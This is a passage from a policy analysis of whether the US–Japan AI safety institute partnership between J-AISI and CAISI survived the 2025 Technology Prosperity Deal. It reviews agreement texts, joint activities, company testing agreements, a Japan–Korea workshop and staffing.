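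The US government also wanted its allies' rules to suit American companies. One purpose of the deals Kratsios signed on that trip was to align "regulatory and standards approaches", according to the White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea*. The South Korean deal includes work to reduce burdens on technology companies, but the White House's summary of the Japanese deal doesn't mention any such work. J-AISI would be an unlikely target for American complaints anyway, because it doesn't regulate anyone and Japan's AI Guidelines for Business are voluntary.

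### What the 2025 deal changed

Kratsios and Kimi Onoda, then Japan's science and technology minister, signed the Technology Prosperity Deal in Tokyo on 28 October 2025. One clause of the Cabinet Office of Japan's *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* calls for "advancing and refocusing" the partnership between J-AISI and CAISI. Most of the deal concerns other subjects, including quantum computing, space, fusion energy and drug supplies. The table compares the clause with the pledge of April 2024.

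| Subject | April 2024 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | AI safety | Promoting AI innovation by fostering a "secure and trustworthy AI ecosystem" |
| Standards | Interoperable standards for AI safety | Development of industry standards |
| Testing | Interoperable methods and evaluations | Best practices in metrology, the science of measurement, and a better understanding of advanced models |
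| Use of AI in particular sectors | Not mentioned | Better understanding, to encourage adoption |
| Guidance for companies | A crosswalk between the two countries' frameworks | Mutual understanding of guidelines, in a separate clause that names neither institute |
| Setting up the institutes | Mutual support | Not mentioned |

Much of the technical work could continue under the new wording. For example, a joint effort by the two institutes to find a reliable way to measure whether a model can write malicious software would have counted as cooperation on evaluations in 2024 and would count as metrology in 2025. It would also improve the two governments' understanding of advanced models.

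The clause on guidelines also keeps the aim of interoperability. In it, the two governments intend to harmonise practices "as applicable", which is close to the purpose of the crosswalks. But the clause doesn't assign this work to J-AISI or CAISI, so other officials could do it.

The reason for cooperating changed more than the subjects did. Safety is the goal in the 2024 text, whereas in the 2025 text security and trustworthiness are means of promoting innovation, and the institutes are to study AI models and their uses "to drive continued AI adoption". The difference would matter most when a test showed that a system was unsafe. For example, publishing a finding that a type of AI system was unsafe in hospitals would clearly serve the 2024 goal, but it would serve the 2025 goal only if it led to better systems that hospitals were more willing to buy.

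In the memorandum's passage on AI, the word "safety" appears only in J-AISI's name. The clause on the institutes also no longer mentions evaluations, although metrology covers some of the same work. The clause also drops mutual support in setting up the institutes, but this matters less because both had existed for well over a year.

Japan may not have found the new purpose hard to accept. In its status report, J-AISI describes its task as dealing with the risks of AI while promoting innovation, and says it wants to help make Japan the best country in the world for developing and using AI. But J-AISI published the report five months after the deal, so the deal may have influenced the wording.

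The memorandum isn't legally binding and commits neither government to spend money. Either side can end it by written notice, which takes effect after 180 days if they can't agree on a date. These terms don't make it weaker than the 2024 pledge, which was also non-binding and came with no budget for the institutes. The memorandum is firmer in one respect, because ministers signed a text that names both bodies and describes what they should work on.

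The choice of signatories may also be a weakness on the American side. Japan's signatory, the Cabinet Office, helps direct J-AISI's work. The White House science office signed for the United States, but CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department and takes its instructions from Lutnick. The White House could presumably get the department to cooperate, but the memorandum contains no timetable, list of projects or instruction to CAISI.

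The clause also gave Japan no special position. In its summary of the two deals, the White House described CAISI's partnerships with the Japanese and South Korean institutes in identical words, saying both were to refocus on "metrology and standards innovation".

McKenzie also interviewed Cole Donovan of the Federation of American Scientists, who had worked on international science policy at the White House and the State Department. Donovan thought the deals could lead to significant collaboration if they got enough support, but warned that tangible results might take years because new projects could need a full review in each country. Earlier in 2025 the State Department had closed its Office of Science and Technology Cooperation, which oversaw thousands of international research agreements. The department had helped J-AISI translate the AI RMF in 2024, so J-AISI may have lost some useful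 contacts when the office closed, though there is no direct evidence of this.

### What the two institutes have done together since

J-AISI's status report covers the Japanese fiscal year from April 2025 to March 2026. Its section on international work lists exchanges of views with eleven partners, including the United States. The others are the European Commission, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Kenya, Malaysia, Malta and South Korea.

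The entry doesn't give the date or topic of the American exchange or name the American body. J-AISI may have talked to CAISI, the State Department, or, in the first two months of the fiscal year, the US AISI. The report lists no joint product with CAISI.

It does describe a study of American practice. J-AISI and a US research firm used interviews and case studies to find out how organisations, mainly in finance, combine AI governance with cybersecurity risk management. J-AISI then shared the results with Japanese ministries. This shows that J-AISI still wants to learn from the United States, but a contract with a private firm isn't cooperation between the institutes.

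J-AISI's website lists eight international activities between November 2024 and October 2026, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (2026), an article on a Japanese news site. They include joint testing reports, a forum that J-AISI hosted, two memoranda with American companies and a workshop with South Korea. None is a bilateral activity with the US AISI or CAISI.

The list is incomplete, so an event's absence from it is weak evidence that the event didn't happen. For example, it omits the International Network's meetings in San Diego and India and a red-teaming challenge in Singapore in January 2026, all of which J-AISI took part in, according to its status report. A meeting with CAISI could easily be missing too. J-AISI is less likely to have left a joint guide or a set of joint test results out of both the list and the yearly report, since it describes much smaller projects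 there in detail.

NIST's announcements about TRAINS and CAISI's company agreements do not mention Japan, but they concern American agencies and developers, so NIST had no particular reason to mention a foreign partner.

### The October 2026 progress statement

The two governments reviewed the Technology Prosperity Deal almost a year after signing it. On 4 October 2026 in Kyoto, Kratsios met Toshiharu Furukawa, who by then held Onoda's post. The governments released a joint statement the next day, according to Targeted News Service.

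IANS's *US, Japan deepen technology partnership* (2026), a detailed news summary of the statement, mentions neither institute and reports no result of their work. The summary may have omitted a mention of the institutes, but it covers ground stations that support a space telescope, and a substantial joint project on AI measurement would have been at least as newsworthy.

According to IANS, the governments promised closer dialogue on AI, which the statement calls "super intelligence". They also plan to develop best practices for industry standards and keep the environment for innovation secure. This closely resembles the language about J-AISI and CAISI in the 2025 memorandum, and officials may have had the two institutes in mind. But the governments had already promised in 2025 to work towards best practices, so repeating the promise is not progress.

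Other parts of the deal had moved faster. American and Japanese regulators had set up a platform to share information on advanced drug manufacturing, and the governments had chosen essential ingredients for a first study of drug supply chains. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strengthens U.S.-Japan Alliance* (2026) had cited cooperation on these supply chains under the deal as early as March. The October statement also covered the Genesis Mission partnership, which already had research teams. Some officials produced results within a year, though Donovan's warning about slow results was reasonable.

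The new AI plans in the statement are mostly about using the technology. The governments want to combine Japanese robots and industrial data with American AI models through joint research programmes and competitions. They also want to encourage Indo-Pacific countries to adopt trusted AI. In connection with this, IANS reports that the United States reaffirmed a $20 million commitment from 2025, which Japan intends to match. The two institutes could contribute by testing robots or advising other governments, but IANS mentions no such role for them.

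### Agreements with AI companies

Both institutes have worked with AI companies, and their agreements show how different the two have become. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let its staff do research on the companies' models and evaluate them before and after release. Developers often give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards or none, so testers can see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies may take part.

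J-AISI signed a memorandum with Anthropic on 29 October 2025, the day after the Technology Prosperity Deal, and another with OpenAI on 29 May 2026. *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました* (2026) describes the OpenAI memorandum as an agreement to "explore opportunities for cooperation" on safety evaluation, benchmarks and cybersecurity. The two sides will exchange views on the safety needs of particular industries and share what they have learned about evaluation methods. The notice doesn't mention access to unreleased models.

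CAISI therefore has experience of testing advanced models before their public release, which would be very useful to J-AISI. J-AISI's memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI do not provide that experience, although the US AISI had signed agreements with the same two companies in 2024. J-AISI wrote in its status report that Japan should watch how the US government works with companies and look for similar arrangements. It seems to be treating the US work as a foreign example, and nothing in the passage suggests that CAISI was sharing its methods.

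J-AISI has begun testing models itself. It examined how well AI models can write code for cyberattacks, and called the ability of open-weight models, which anyone can download, "limited". The open-weight model GLM-5.2 averaged 2.80 points out of 16, against 5.22 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun. J-AISI also plans to build facilities where third parties can evaluate AI and to study the misuse of the most advanced models. TRAINS also covers cyberattack risks, so the two institutes could now compare their methods in this area.

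### The workshop with South Korea

J-AISI held its first joint technical workshop with South Korea's AI safety institute on 8 and 9 October 2026, with thirty researchers and engineers from the two institutes taking part. On the first day, the Koreans presented their policy research and model evaluations, and the Japanese presented their trials in health care and robotics and their work on data and conformity assessment.

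The second day was more technical. J-AISI explained JAI-Trust, its project to build Japanese benchmarks for the safety and security of generative AI. The project has separate groups for problems such as bias, disinformation and information leaks. Staff from both institutes then discussed how to test models across languages and cultures. The Koreans also introduced their red teaming of multimodal models, which can process images or sound as well as text.

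J-AISI announced no signed agreement or plan for joint work, and said the workshop was meant to create a basis for regular exchange. But outsiders can tell when the institutes met, how many people came and what they discussed. Nihon Jiji Shimbun concluded from J-AISI's list that this was the first time technical staff from J-AISI and a single foreign counterpart had met to compare methods. If so, J-AISI had never held such a workshop with the American institute, even while Biden was president.

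### Whether a lack of staff explains the gap

J-AISI has a staff of about 30, including part-timers. It put the American institute and the EU's AI Office at about 60 each, and Britain's institute at about 200. J-AISI still called the American body "US AISI" in this comparison, so the American figure may date from before June 2025.

The AI Basic Plan, which Japan's cabinet approved in December 2025, would double J-AISI's staff. That would match the American figure but leave J-AISI less than a third the size of the British institute. Hiring may be slow, since J-AISI reported in March 2026 that AI specialists were scarce and that public-sector pay limits made them harder to attract.

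J-AISI's small staff probably limits how many partnerships it can maintain, but that isn't a full explanation, because the same staff worked with South Korea, on Singapore's red-teaming challenge and on memoranda with two American companies. CAISI's priorities may matter more. Its announced work is mainly for American agencies and developers, and J-AISI has only just begun testing models, so it may not yet have much to offer CAISI.

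### Surviving partnership or paper one

There is some evidence that the partnership survived with a new purpose. Both governments named the institutes in the 2025 memorandum, although they could have let the 2024 pledge lapse. Standards and measurement remain on the agenda, and bilateral work with an ally suits the Trump administration's policy. J-AISI recorded at least one exchange of views with the United States in fiscal 2025, and both institutes still belong to the International Network.

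Most of this evidence concerns intentions, however. The only bilateral activity it includes is the exchange of views, and J-AISI gave no details of that. The public record therefore fits a mostly nominal partnership better than an active one. The change of administration can't fully explain this, because the last crosswalk appeared in September 2024, nine months before the US AISI became CAISI.

The institutes may also have privately exchanged technical information, such as test methods or warnings about particular models. Some of CAISI's testing is classified, and governments have good reasons to keep details of AI-assisted cyberattacks secret. Such exchanges would be valuable, but they can't count as delivery of the pledge without a public record. Any joint work with CAISI is most likely to appear in J-AISI's next yearly report, probably due around March 2027.
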